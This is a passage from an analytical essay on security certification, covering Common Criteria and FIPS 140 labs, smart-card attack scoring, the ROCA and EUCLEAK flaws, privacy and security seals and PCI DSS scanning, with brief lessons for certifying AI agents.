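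Competition between laboratories can therefore support high standards if buyers care about quality, can refuse to buy and know which laboratories are strict. Lerner and Tirole conclude that where users find a standard only mildly attractive, regulation cannot improve on private choices. A sponsor with a very attractive standard has less need to convince anyone and can use a friendlier certifier. When the choice of certifiers is limited, the sponsor has to make more concessions to users than it would like.

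In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole tested the theory on bodies that set technical standards. As the theory predicts, bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions, and better standards tended to go to the friendlier bodies. But companies that use those standards can often judge them and are usually free to ignore them.

Buyers of Common Criteria products were in a weaker position. American national security agencies had to buy evaluated products, and up to EAL4 their government treated certificates from all nine issuing countries alike. If buyers in the example cannot tell laboratories apart, a vendor gains nothing by choosing a strict one. Every vendor goes to the laboratory that passes everything, and the average certified product is worth 50. Buyers who would have to pay 60 should then stop buying, but agencies that must buy certified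 products will keep buying them, so vendors still want the certificate even though it no longer separates good products from bad ones.

### Certificates as protection from blame

Lerner and Tirole assume that users want quality, but Anderson's argument about liability implies that many buyers mainly want a defence in case the product fails. A lenient certificate serves that purpose as well as a strict one and costs less. In the 2008 edition of his textbook, Anderson compared Common Criteria evaluations to a rubber crutch, which has many uses, including "winning a judge's sympathy", but should not carry serious weight.

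The scheme's rules did not discourage this use. Anderson notes that they do not cover liability, so a laboratory that passed a bad product and a buyer that relied on the result owed nothing under the scheme to the people who suffered the loss.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If buyers want quality but cannot tell laboratories apart, publishing each laboratory's record would help. If they mainly want protection from blame, they will ignore the record, and someone has to make them bear more of the loss.

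### Differences between countries

Both theories imply that vendors will seek out lenient laboratories, and several people with experience of the scheme believed vendors did so. Shapiro told Route Fifty that vendors who could not get what they wanted from one evaluator were "walking down the street to a second evaluator", and insisted that people had observed this. Paller claimed that some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because they were easier than American ones.

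Anderson also ranks countries by how difficult their evaluations are. By his account, German evaluations are almost impossibly difficult and Dutch ones are in the middle, while laboratories in Spain and Hungary are allowed to go easy on sponsors. He estimates that a German evaluation costs perhaps three times as much as a Hungarian one. He adds that nobody inside the system can discuss these differences publicly without causing a diplomatic incident.

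All of this is testimony from critics, none of whom names a product or compares two laboratories' results on the same product. Anderson published his ranking in 2020, and it probably describes later years, because in early 2006 GAO listed Spain and Hungary as accepting certificates under the mutual recognition arrangement but not issuing them. Price differences also prove little by themselves, because wages differ between countries. The accounts make it likely that vendors shopped around, but they do not show how much the quality of evaluations suffered. The strongest evidence that an auditor's pay affects its findings comes from a randomised trial outside computer security.

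Governments had ways to maintain standards. NIST reviewed American laboratories every year, though its accreditation recognized a laboratory's competence and did not guarantee any particular result. NIAP also checked each evaluation, but it was short of staff. In fiscal year 2005 it lost about ten reviewers, and a replacement took one to two years to train. In early 2006 it had 142 products under evaluation and was receiving five to seven more each month.

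GCHQ argued that oversight of this kind prevented laboratories from competing to be lenient. It told its critics that the lack of revoked licences could equally show that its gentler methods worked. The licence record fits either view, and repeated tests of the same products by different laboratories would have been much more informative.

### Two approved payment terminals

The payment terminals that Cambridge researchers broke into are better evidence for Anderson's argument about blame. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined the Ingenico i3300, with its hidden compartment, and the Dione Xtreme. Visa had approved both, and the Ingenico had also passed the evaluation run by APACS.

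The written requirements were demanding. A vendor could meet Visa's in several ways, such as by showing that defeating the terminal's tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 or that planting a device to steal PINs would take more than ten hours. The APACS profile required a terminal to detect such a device with high probability or respond to it automatically. The researchers bought terminals online for less than $20 each and, with practice, defeated both models in minutes using cheap materials. In February 2008 they repeated the attack for BBC television on a working terminal in a London shop, with the owner's consent, and obtained a journalist's card details and PIN.

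The designers had protected the banks' secret keys fairly well, but the card and the terminal exchanged the customer's PIN without encryption. British banks had issued cards that could not encrypt it, which saved them perhaps a dollar on each of 70 million cards. An evaluator who looked only at the terminal might not have known about that decision. The payment system had 726 pages of core specifications and another 2,126 on testing, but no single document explained how the parts were supposed to protect one another. Drimer and colleagues suspected that no cheap, compact terminal could have met the requirements, yet the laboratories had approved these terminals.

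AI agents present a similar difficulty, because a company may connect a certified model to its own tools and grant it permissions that the laboratory never saw.

In November 2007 the researchers sent a draft to the organisations involved, asking whether anyone would withdraw the approvals or discipline the laboratories. Visa did not acknowledge the draft, Ingenico did not answer the questions, and Verifone, which by then owned Dione, referred the researchers to others. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective. It argued that the attack was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had simpler methods. It refused to withdraw the terminals or name the laboratories, and said it knew of no credible evaluation process in which the reports were public.

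GCHQ, by contrast, told them that the mutual recognition arrangement required reports on certified products to be public. But the Ingenico had only been "evaluated", and GCHQ did not object to anyone using that word. The banks could therefore use the Common Criteria name, and the protection it gave them in court, without accepting the scheme's oversight.

Organisations that valued the approval mainly as a defence would probably behave this way. But this is only one case, and the official scheme had not certified either terminal, so it tells us more about how easily others could use the reputation of official certificates than about the quality of those certificates. The survey of federal agencies does not settle whether other buyers had the same motive. Eleven of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products told GAO that having them available helped with purchasing decisions, which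 could be true whether an agency wanted better security or a defence against criticism.

Drimer and colleagues proposed that certification bodies should register "Common Criteria" as a trademark and enforce it. They also wanted those bodies to pay $10,000 to anyone who found a vulnerability in an EAL3 product that the public had to rely on, and $100,000 for an EAL4 product. Careless laboratories would then cost the certification bodies money, which would give those bodies a reason to act. Such rewards could work for an AI agent that outside researchers can use and attack. They would do little to test a developer's claim that it had followed its own safety procedures, because outsiders cannot see the company's records.

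## 1994–2026: Encryption modules and smart cards

Vendor-paid laboratories are best regarded for their work on encryption modules and smart cards. An encryption module is the part of a product that encrypts data and holds the secret keys. It may be a software library, a chip or a sealed box in a data centre. In 1994 the US government set security requirements for these modules in a standard called FIPS 140-1, and on 17 July 1995 NIST and the Canadian government launched a programme to certify products against it (NIST, 1995). 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) criticises the programme but says it killed off a generation of worthless encryption products.

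The vendor hires an accredited laboratory, as under the Common Criteria. NIST and a Canadian government agency act as the certification body. US federal agencies must use certified modules to protect sensitive unclassified data.

### What a FIPS 140 laboratory checks

The standard's four levels differ mostly in physical protection. The descriptions of levels 2 to 4 come from Keyfactor, a company that sells security software.

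- Level 1 requires approved encryption methods, correctly implemented, and very little physical protection. Software modules usually have this level.
- Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show signs of tampering, and makes operators log in by role.
- Level 3 adds the ability to detect tampering and respond to it, and makes each operator log in individually.
- Level 4 adds physical protection against advanced attacks.

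A higher level therefore means a better-protected product, whereas a higher EAL under the Common Criteria means a closer examination.

NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream* divides the laboratory's work into reviewing the vendor's documents, inspecting the source code and running the module. The work covers specific areas, such as how the module generates and manages keys and whether it tests itself. According to ICMC's conference presentation *FIPS 140 Validation Process*, everything else, including penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, needs a separate examination.

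The most distinctive part is the testing of the encryption algorithms. With a given key and message, a correct implementation must produce one particular output, so the laboratory feeds the module a set of inputs and compares its outputs with the known answers. The module passes or fails, so a vendor gains nothing on this part by looking for a lenient laboratory. The tests can also cover many cases with little effort. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) reports that the test record for one version of the Go programming language's encryption module ran to 3,366 rows, because it covered many algorithms on many combinations of operating system and processor.

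Comparing outputs with known answers cannot show whether a module's keys are unpredictable, because a good random number generator has no correct output. NIST reviews the source of randomness separately, and that review depends more on judgement. In February 2026 the Go module had passed all its algorithm tests but was held up in this review. The laboratory had not asked the developers for data that NIST might require, and the test procedures did not appear to be public.

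After testing a module, the laboratory recommends it for certification and sends its evidence to the government. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the steps that follow. Reviewers first check the submission for obvious gaps, then examine it in full and send comments to the laboratory, which may have to do more testing. The government conducts a final review before it issues a certificate.

### What the tests found and missed

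Unlike the American Common Criteria scheme, which never collected figures on flaws, the FIPS programme gathered them from its laboratories. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reported that 80 of the 164 modules submitted had security flaws in physical protection, random number generation or key handling. So did 88 of 332 algorithm implementations. By 2011 the share of flawed modules had risen to 61%, and vendors had corrected those flaws during testing, according to NIST's *ITL’s Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*. A companion NIST handout shows that the share of flawed algorithm implementations had fallen from about 27% to 8%, perhaps because vendors can run known-answer tests themselves before submission.

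NIST concluded that without the programme, federal buyers would have had less than an even chance of getting correctly implemented encryption. That assumes vendors would have sold the modules as submitted, but some may have left errors for the laboratory to find because they were paying it to look. These are still the best figures any of the early schemes produced. Laboratories found real faults in around half of what they tested, although the figures do not show how many faults they missed.

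Some of the faults they missed came from the requirements themselves. NIST had approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, and cryptographers came to suspect that the NSA had designed it so that the agency could predict its output. A laboratory could only confirm that a module implemented the generator faithfully. In 2019 the maker of the YubiKey, a small device for logging in to accounts, disclosed a flaw in its FIPS-certified model that the ordinary consumer model did not have. The self-tests that the standard required at start-up left predictable data in memory, and the device used that data where it needed random numbers.

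Buyers may also turn off the certified mode that the laboratory examined. The 808bits post reports one sales engineer's estimate that over 90% of customers who bought certified key-storage devices from a large manufacturer ran them with that mode disabled. The post describes this as often the right engineering choice. But if the estimate is roughly right, many of these customers pay for a certificate that does not cover how they run the device.

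### Certified versions and security fixes

A FIPS certificate covers only the version the laboratory tested, so when the vendor repairs a flaw, the repaired version has no certificate. An agency that must use certified encryption then has to choose between keeping the certified module with its known flaw and switching to the repaired but uncertified one.

NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated December 2026) strongly recommends installing the fix and then having the new version certified. NIST offers a faster review for fixes to published vulnerabilities. But it leaves the decision to each organisation, saying it has neither the information nor the authority to make it.

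Vendors can reduce the problem by keeping the certified part small. OpenSSL, a free encryption library used in many products, puts its certified code in a separate component. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists nearly 70 vulnerabilities since the certified version 3.1.2. Only six affected the certified component, one of them solely in a later version, so users could install most fixes without touching certified code. For flaws in the certified code, OpenSSL suggested workarounds, some of them hard to follow. One flaw could leak information through the time it took to make a digital signature, and OpenSSL advised against making such signatures where an attacker might be running code in the same data centre, which a public cloud customer cannot easily know.

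Many vendors apparently don't update their modules after certification. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* looked at 415 modules certified under FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, and found no public record of an update for 324 (78%). Some of these may have needed no repair, and vendors may have fixed others without seeking a new certificate. Peter Hesse, commenting on the post, blamed the rules, because a vendor that changes the code faces another fee and another long wait, which makes it cheaper to leave a bug in place.

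Certifying a smaller part of a product also leaves more of it unexamined. Many devices depend on a bootloader, the program that starts the device and checks that its software is genuine. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* points out that several certified modules rely on versions of a bootloader called U-Boot that their certification does not cover. The security company Binarly, which the post's author advises, found flaws in how U-Boot processes the files it is supposed to verify, although the encryption worked correctly.

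### The queue and the end of FIPS 140-2

Government review became the bottleneck. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing and review had recently taken up to two years, while encryption software now changes every few weeks or months. It attributes the delays to a shortage of staff and to incomplete and ambiguous submissions. Lawlor (2025) wrote in September that the programme had about 15 staff and that 236 modules were on the government's list. NIST planned to give some simple modules a lighter review to clear the queue by mid-2026.

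It missed that date. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, counted 285 modules in review in July 2026 and another 234 in laboratories. By 30 November the number with the government had fallen to 181, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. Only 13 of these were waiting for a reviewer to start, and four of those, all from the memory-chip maker SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025. Most of the rest were under review or in exchanges of comments. If the lighter reviews helped reduce the backlog, part of the reduction came from reviewers examining less.

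Waits for certification have varied widely. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that one Intel module spent 250 days in the queue and then 91 days in review. The Go module received its certificate in November 2026, about nine months after the software came out. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) lists that certificate as valid until November 2031. Hurst's *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (2026) reports that OpenSSL's new version took about 19 months. It also found that only 23 of 854 certification records in December 2026 covered either of two new algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Organisations that must adopt these algorithms and may only use certified modules therefore have few products to choose from.

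NIST is now automating part of the process. Laboratories will submit evidence in a form that software can check for gaps before a person reads it. Celi and colleagues still want a human reviewer who can notice, for example, that a vendor has submitted a network switch as a software module.

The queue mattered more in 2026 because old certificates were about to lapse. NIST had stopped taking new submissions under FIPS 140-2 in April 2022, and its timeline had all remaining certificates under that standard moving to a historical list on 22 September 2026 (NIST, 2019). Agencies should not buy modules on the list for new systems. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that the change also affects systems already in use. Cloud providers whose new modules were still in the queue could switch to another certified module, stay on the old one, or adopt the new one early. FedRAMP told them it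 "cannot and will not help you make a decision here", but those that chose either of the last two options had to record the decision as an open vulnerability.

A certificate could thus expire on a fixed date even if nobody had found a fault in the module, while another module could keep its certificate despite a published flaw. Fixed expiry dates are simple to administer and force vendors to meet newer requirements, but they are a poor indicator of which products are unsafe.

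### How smart-card laboratories test

A criminal can take a bank card home and work on it with laboratory equipment. Laboratories that evaluate smart cards under the Common Criteria therefore attack the chip themselves. Rules from Common Criteria (2006) require them to have staff who know how chips fail and how to attack encryption, as well as tools ranging from standard equipment to custom-built devices. In a presentation for the attack experts' working group, Schröder of the German company T-Systems says that evaluators must demonstrate an attack on the actual product to show that the attack applies.

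The laboratory then scores each attack that works. It gives points for the time the attack takes, the attacker's skill, the inside knowledge and equipment required, and how many sample cards the attacker uses up. The laboratory scores the work of discovering the attack separately from the work of repeating it on another card, and adds the two. The total for the easiest attack determines the chip's rating, using bands given by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips:

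| Points for the easiest attack | The chip resists attackers whose ability is |
|---|---|
| 31 or more | High |
| 25–30 | Moderate |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic |
| 16–20 | Basic |
| 15 or fewer | Too low to earn a rating |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack scores 20 points for the effort of discovering it and 8 for the effort of repeating it. The total of 28 means the chip resists attackers of moderate ability. If someone then sells a tool that reduces the score for repeating the attack to 2, the total drops to 22 and the chip's rating falls by one band, although the chip has not changed. A requirement such as "withstand ten minutes of picking" cannot reflect this kind of change.

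Laboratories also need to know which attacks to try. Tony Boswell, who worked for a British testing company, explains in the programme of CARDIS's *Workshop on Physical Attacks* that the general Common Criteria rules were too generic to produce consistent results between laboratories or over time, or to ensure that testers used up-to-date attacks. An expert group called JHAS responded with a shared catalogue of attack methods and detailed guidance on scoring them. Five European governments contributed to the 2013 edition of the guidance, Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, now publishes the guidance for the European certification scheme and released version 2 of *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) in February 2025.

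The group includes certification bodies, laboratories, chip makers and users, according to Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup*. Eurosmart, a trade association, runs the group, and one of its directors works for the chip maker STMicroelectronics. Companies whose chips the laboratories test therefore help decide how many points an attack deserves. But they know their designs best, so excluding them would probably make the catalogue worse.

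IPA's *JISEC-Evaluation and Certification[Hardware]* describes how staff from Japan's certification body trained at European laboratories and helped to develop sample cards for testing how well a laboratory can break in. Such a test checks a laboratory's competence more directly than reviewing its paperwork. A certification body for AI agents could do the same by giving laboratories an agent with known weaknesses and counting how many they find.

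Smart cards also have demanding customers. *Assurance and Sustainability* names banks and governments among the keenest buyers of certified products. If criminals can copy a bank's cards, the bank has to replace them and may have to cover forged payments. If a government's identity cards fail, it has to deal with its own citizens. The Cambridge researchers defeated payment terminals that protected the banks' keys much better than customers' PINs, which also suggests that protection is best where the buyer would bear the loss. But smart-card laboratories differ from others in both their customers and their methods, so it is hard to say how much of their reputation comes from each.

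### ROCA, 2017

In October 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed a flaw called ROCA in a software library from the German chip maker Infineon. The library created keys for RSA, a common encryption method in which the owner publishes one key and keeps another secret. To save time on slow chips, it chose prime numbers that followed a hidden pattern, which let an attacker calculate the secret key from the public one without physical access to the card. The researchers estimated that this would cost up to about $40,000 for keys of a widely used length and less than $100 for shorter ones.

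Infineon's chips had passed the kind of expert testing smart-card laboratories are known for. The faulty keys encrypted and signed correctly, so a functional test would not have revealed the flaw. The researchers noticed the pattern by comparing large numbers of keys from different products.

Estonia had about 750,000 affected identity cards, which people used to sign contracts and vote online. The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017 but didn't alert Estonia's information security authority until the end of August. In early November the government suspended the cards' digital functions until their owners installed an update that switched the cards to a different kind of key.

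The card's certification did little to help Estonia find out about the flaw sooner. An identity card contains a chip, which contains a library, and each may have a certificate that refers to the others. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) found that these relationships were unclear and hard to find in thousands of PDF files. The team, which included two of ROCA's discoverers, had to write software to trace which certified products a flaw affected. A certification body could have kept a list of each product's components from the start, since every vendor had to declare them.

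### EUCLEAK, 2024

In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published a flaw called EUCLEAK in another part of Infineon's library. The time the chip took for one step of a digital signature varied slightly with a secret value, and the chip's electromagnetic signals revealed the difference. Roche used this to recover a secret key from a YubiKey 5. By his count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

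An attacker would need to obtain and open the victim's device, and would need specialist skill and equipment costing about €11,000. The manufacturer had already replaced the library in new devices, but owners of older ones could not update them.

Janovsky and colleagues name two earlier flaws, Minerva and TPM-Fail, that also exposed secret keys in certified products. Both came from similar timing differences during signing. By 2024 this kind of mistake was familiar, so it is harder to excuse the evaluators for missing it in a library they had examined so many times.

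### How far attack testing limited the damage

EUCLEAK supports the more favourable view of smart-card testing. The scoring system is meant to make attacks difficult rather than impossible, and this one required theft, expertise and costly equipment for each victim. By contrast, cheap materials were enough to defeat the approved payment terminals in minutes.

ROCA is harder to reconcile with that view. An attacker needed only a public key and rented computers, and every card that used the library had the same fault. Attacking all of Estonia's cards would still have cost criminals too much, but attacking a single valuable target could have been worth the money. Expert testing seems to have been good at making physical attacks on a single card expensive, but it was much less reliable at finding a mathematical fault in software that many products shared.

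If each of 80 evaluations had an independent 10% chance of finding the EUCLEAK flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. Since they all missed it, either the chance of finding it was far below 10% or the evaluations were not independent. A lack of independence is likely to be at least part of the explanation, because laboratories used the same catalogue and scoring guidance and could build on earlier evaluations of the same library.

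Many AI agents similarly run on a small number of underlying models. If laboratories run the same catalogue of attacks against 80 agents built on one model, they may learn little more about that model than they did from the first few. The researchers who found ROCA and EUCLEAK worked outside the certification schemes and used their own methods. A scheme for agents would need to give such researchers access to the certified versions and a way to report a flaw to everyone who relies on the same model.

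## 1997–2026: Certifying companies instead of products

An online shop can use certified encryption and still leave its customer database open to the internet. A product certificate does not cover mistakes the shop makes during setup, so since the late 1990s other schemes have examined the companies that run the products. Ross Anderson writes in *Assurance and Sustainability* that compliance is still the main driver of security investment, although it now relies less on evaluated products. He says the Big Four accounting firms set the policy for general business systems and the card industry sets it for payments.

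### What the assessors examine

The schemes differ most in how much the company under examination can decide for itself.

| Scheme | Who writes the requirements | Who sets the scope | What the assessor sees | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe privacy seal | TRUSTe | The website's owner | Mostly the owner's own answers, and later users' complaints | Privacy policy and practices |
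| Website security seal | The company that sells the seal | The website's owner | Whatever an automated scan can reach from outside | A live website |
| ISO 27001 | International standards bodies | The company | Policies, risk assessments, records and interviews | A management system |
| PCI DSS, for card payments | A council founded by the card brands | The standard, which covers every system that handles card data | A questionnaire and an outside scan, plus an on-site audit of large merchants | A set of controls, some of them on live systems |
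| SOC 2 | American accountants' institute (criteria) and the company (controls) | The company | Samples of records | A set of controls |
| FedRAMP, for US government cloud services | NIST | The cloud provider, subject to government review | A security plan, test results and regular scans | A set of controls on a live system |

Under ISO 27001, the company chooses which part of its business to certify, assesses the risks there and picks controls. If it leaves out a control on the standard's reference list, it must explain why in writing. The auditor then checks that the company follows its own plan. An AI developer could certify only its customer-support platform, and the certificate would give buyers no information about the team that tests its models.

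A SOC 2 audit produces an auditor's report instead of a certificate, though buyers often treat the two alike. The accountants' institute publishes general criteria, such as keeping unauthorised people out of systems, and each company designs its own controls to meet them. Two companies with clean reports may have quite different controls, and a buyer has to read both reports to find out. A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks whether the controls worked over a period of months. The company pays the auditor and usually shares the report only with customers who agree to keep it confidential.

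FedRAMP gives cloud providers less freedom. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) explains that NIST sorts government systems into low, moderate and high impact, based on the harm a breach could do, and publishes the controls that agencies draw on for each level. The cloud provider normally hires the assessor, but a government official decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

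### Sites with a TRUSTe seal were less trustworthy

Privacy seals were an early attempt to certify companies for ordinary consumers. Websites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year to display its seal on registration and checkout pages. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the seal was any use to a visitor. Suppose a visitor starts with some belief about how likely a site is to be trustworthy and then sees a seal. By Bayes' rule, the seal should raise that belief only if

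P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

which means that trustworthy sites must hold the seal more often than untrustworthy ones do.

To check this, Edelman looked up about half a million of the most popular websites in the ratings of SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers, which it then scanned for spyware. SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, or 5.4%, compared with 2.5% of sites without one, so visitors should have trusted a site slightly less if it had the seal.

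Sites with TRUSTe seals tended to be complicated, which gave them more ways to fail an automated test. But the difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and when he controlled for popularity.

His explanation is adverse selection. Untrustworthy sites gain more from a badge of trust than reputable sites do, so they are more eager to apply, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. It relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves and had revoked two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 TRUSTe investigated Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later sued Gratis for selling 7.2 million people's details in breach of its own privacy policy.

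Edelman suggests that visitors were slow to learn that the seal was a bad sign, so sites still had a reason to pay for it and later members benefited from the reputation of the early ones. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy by his measure, but 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 were. He had no ratings from the earlier years and applied recent ones to old membership lists, so this trend is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

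TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants on average did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. These figures suggest that applicants did some work, but they do not compare certified sites with others. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor penalised sites for heavy junk mail and bundled adware, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict. The study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to what visitors cared about, but not that members broke TRUSTe's rules.

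A rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, BBBOnLine, did better. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Three of its 287 sites in the sample, about 1%, were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones was not statistically significant. Careful checking took time, and the scheme built up a backlog. It had issued only 631 certificates, and then closed to new applicants. Most websites went to the certifier that asked for less, as vendors had done when they shopped around for laboratories.

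### A faulty shop in front of eight seal companies

Security companies such as McAfee and Symantec sold another kind of seal, for websites that had passed a scan for vulnerabilities or malware. Their software usually scanned each customer's site daily or weekly. If the owner didn't fix a flaw in time, most of the companies hid the seal, so visitors could not tell a site that had failed from one that had never applied.

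*Clubbing Seals*, a 2014 paper by Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, examined ten such companies, which charged between $84 and $2,388 a year. The researchers built an online shop with 12 known vulnerabilities and signed up with eight of the companies. The best one found five of the 11 flaws it claimed to look for. Two found nothing, because they only listed the site's open connections and checked for certain files. Four of the eight missed a textbook case of SQL injection, a flaw that lets a visitor send commands to the shop's database.

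Some of these misses reflect the limits of automated scanning. The researchers also ran three popular vulnerability scanners, which found five or six of the 11 flaws. But most of the seal companies did worse, so they were not even using the tools available to them.

Apart from the quality of the scans, Van Goethem and colleagues found little evidence that seals identified careful owners. They matched 2,238 sites that had seals with 2,238 that did not, pairing sites of the same type and similar popularity. They then looked for nine signs of good or bad security practice that a visitor can detect without attacking the site. Six showed no significant difference, sites with seals did better on one, and sites without seals did better on two. Unlike Edelman, they found no clear sign that certified sites were worse.

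The researchers also asked 1,000 certified sites for permission to attack them by hand, and nine agreed. They spent up to one working day on each and found severe vulnerabilities in seven. At three of the four shops among them, they could order goods at whatever price they liked. Nine volunteers are too few to represent thousands of sites. The researchers found a flaw in one shop before the test began, when its contact form returned a database error because of the apostrophe in "don't" in their message.

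Withdrawing a seal could alert criminals to a site's unrepaired flaws. Over two months, the seals on 333 sites appeared or disappeared, and a criminal could have watched for these changes to choose targets. A scheme that suspends certificates for AI agents would have the same problem, because attackers could use a suspension to identify a vulnerable agent before its developer had finished the repair.

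### Card payments and the scanning companies

A shop can operate without a seal, but it needs a bank to accept card payments. Visa, Mastercard and three other card brands used this dependence to impose a common standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which has 12 main requirements and 79 more detailed ones. Shops prove their compliance to their bank, and banks prove theirs to the card brands.

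According to *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020), every merchant must fill in a questionnaire and pass a quarterly outside scan. All merchants with more than six million card transactions a year also need an on-site audit, as do some with more than one million. So for most online shops, the only evidence is the scan and the shop's own answers.

The longest questionnaire for merchants has 340 questions. Rahaman and colleagues found that 271 of them concerned company policy or features of the merchant's software that nobody can check automatically from outside. A scanner could verify 31 of the other 69. The bank has to take the merchant's word on the 309 questions a scanner can't verify, and the researchers found no direct legal penalty for answering untruthfully.

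The researchers then set up their own shop to test the scanning companies. It had 35 faults, of which a scanner could detect 29 from outside. The card council's guidelines required a shop to repair 26 of those 29 to pass. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of them approved by the council, made only the repairs each company demanded, and counted the faults left when the shop passed.

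| Scanning company | Faults detected, out of 29 | Faults left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 (approved) | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 (approved) | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (approved, using the same system) | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 (not approved) | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 (not approved) | 7 | 25 |

All six companies passed a shop that sent customers' login details without encryption. They all noticed that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, but only two required a repair. The other four certified the shop anyway, a failure that detection figures alone would have missed. Like the commercial laboratories, the companies had a reason to go easy on paying customers.

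The researchers had to repair 21 faults to satisfy Scanner 2, including some that take substantial programming work. So a demanding scan can greatly improve a shop's security, if the shop has a reason to buy one. Scanner 2 cost $2,190 a year and Scanner 5 cost $250, and a bank would have received a passing report from either.

The researchers next checked 1,203 live shops with a tool that made only harmless requests. Of these, 1,031 (86%) had at least one fault that should have prevented certification. Much of that total came from the 63% of sites that loaded scripts without checking whether anyone had altered them. More serious faults were rarer, with 14% of sites failing to force visitors onto an encrypted connection and 5% exposing their database to the internet. Rahaman and colleagues assumed that these shops had passed a scan, because banks require one, but did not confirm it. Some may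 have been trading without a valid report, which would be their banks' failure, not the scanning companies'.

The council took the findings seriously when the researchers sent them in May 2019, and said it routinely warned or removed scanning companies after customers complained. It already tested each company on a faulty website before approving it, and kept changing the website so that companies could not learn the faults in advance. But a company that knows it is being tested can try harder than it does for a paying customer. The researchers got more realistic results because they signed up as an ordinary shop. Testing an assessor with an AI agent that has known weaknesses would likewise reveal more if a developer submitted the agent under an ordinary contract, without telling the assessor that it was a test.

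### Breaches at compliant companies

In 2013 criminals stole details of 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target. Rahaman and colleagues note that Target was marked as compliant with PCI DSS at the time, as were many other breached merchants. The card brands usually reply that no breached company has turned out to be compliant at the moment of the breach.

Whether the reply is correct depends on what "compliant" means. If it means that an assessor had passed the company, Target is a counterexample. If it means that the company met every requirement at the time, the reply may be correct, but we learn very little about the standard from it. Investigators look for an unmet requirement only after a breach, when they have a strong reason to find one and full access to the company's systems.

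A hypothetical example shows how easily investigators would find a lapse. Suppose a well-run company has a 98% chance of meeting each of the 79 detailed requirements on a given day, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all of them is 0.98^79, or about 20%. About four in five such companies would therefore fail a thorough investigation on any given day, whether or not anyone had broken in. So finding a lapse at a breached company is no evidence that the lapse caused the breach or that compliance would have prevented it.

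The card brands could test the claim by sending the same investigators, with the same access, to a random sample of companies that had not been breached. If these companies had far fewer lapses, that would be good evidence for the standard. Without such a comparison, no breach can count as evidence against the standard.

The reply also affects who pays. A card brand may fine a merchant for a breach that resulted from non-compliance, so a finding that the merchant had fallen out of compliance supports the fine. A PCI certificate protects a merchant from blame less well than a product certificate protects a buyer, because investigators can decide after the breach that the certificate no longer applied.

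AI developers could face a similar dispute. If a certified agent causes harm, the certification body may say that the developer or the customer had departed from the certified settings. That claim could be tested only if the certificate listed the exact settings and someone had recorded, before the harm, which ones were in use.

### Self-assessment by defence suppliers

The US Defense Department's early rules also let suppliers attest that they had the required security controls. According to Schoemaker, a 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they were not meeting many of these controls, including some of the most basic. The sample was small, but the auditors examined the companies directly, which the department had not been doing.

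The department then graded assessments by how much confidence they deserved. A supplier's self-assessment gave low confidence. A government review of the supplier's security plan, plus an interview, gave medium confidence, and only an on-site check that the supplier had carried out the plan gave high confidence. These grades were much like the assurance levels of the Common Criteria.

The department also proposed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which would have required most suppliers to pass an outside audit before they could win a contract. Suppliers and government agencies objected to the burden. The revised plan cut the number of suppliers that needed an audit from about 221,000 to about 78,000, keeping the requirement for systems that would hold more sensitive information. Schoemaker gives estimated annual costs of $14,300 for a self-assessment and $37,000 for an outside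 assessment and certificate, excluding the cost of the security itself. He recommends the same approach for AI, with audits for the riskiest systems and the government giving final approval.

### A short list of controls

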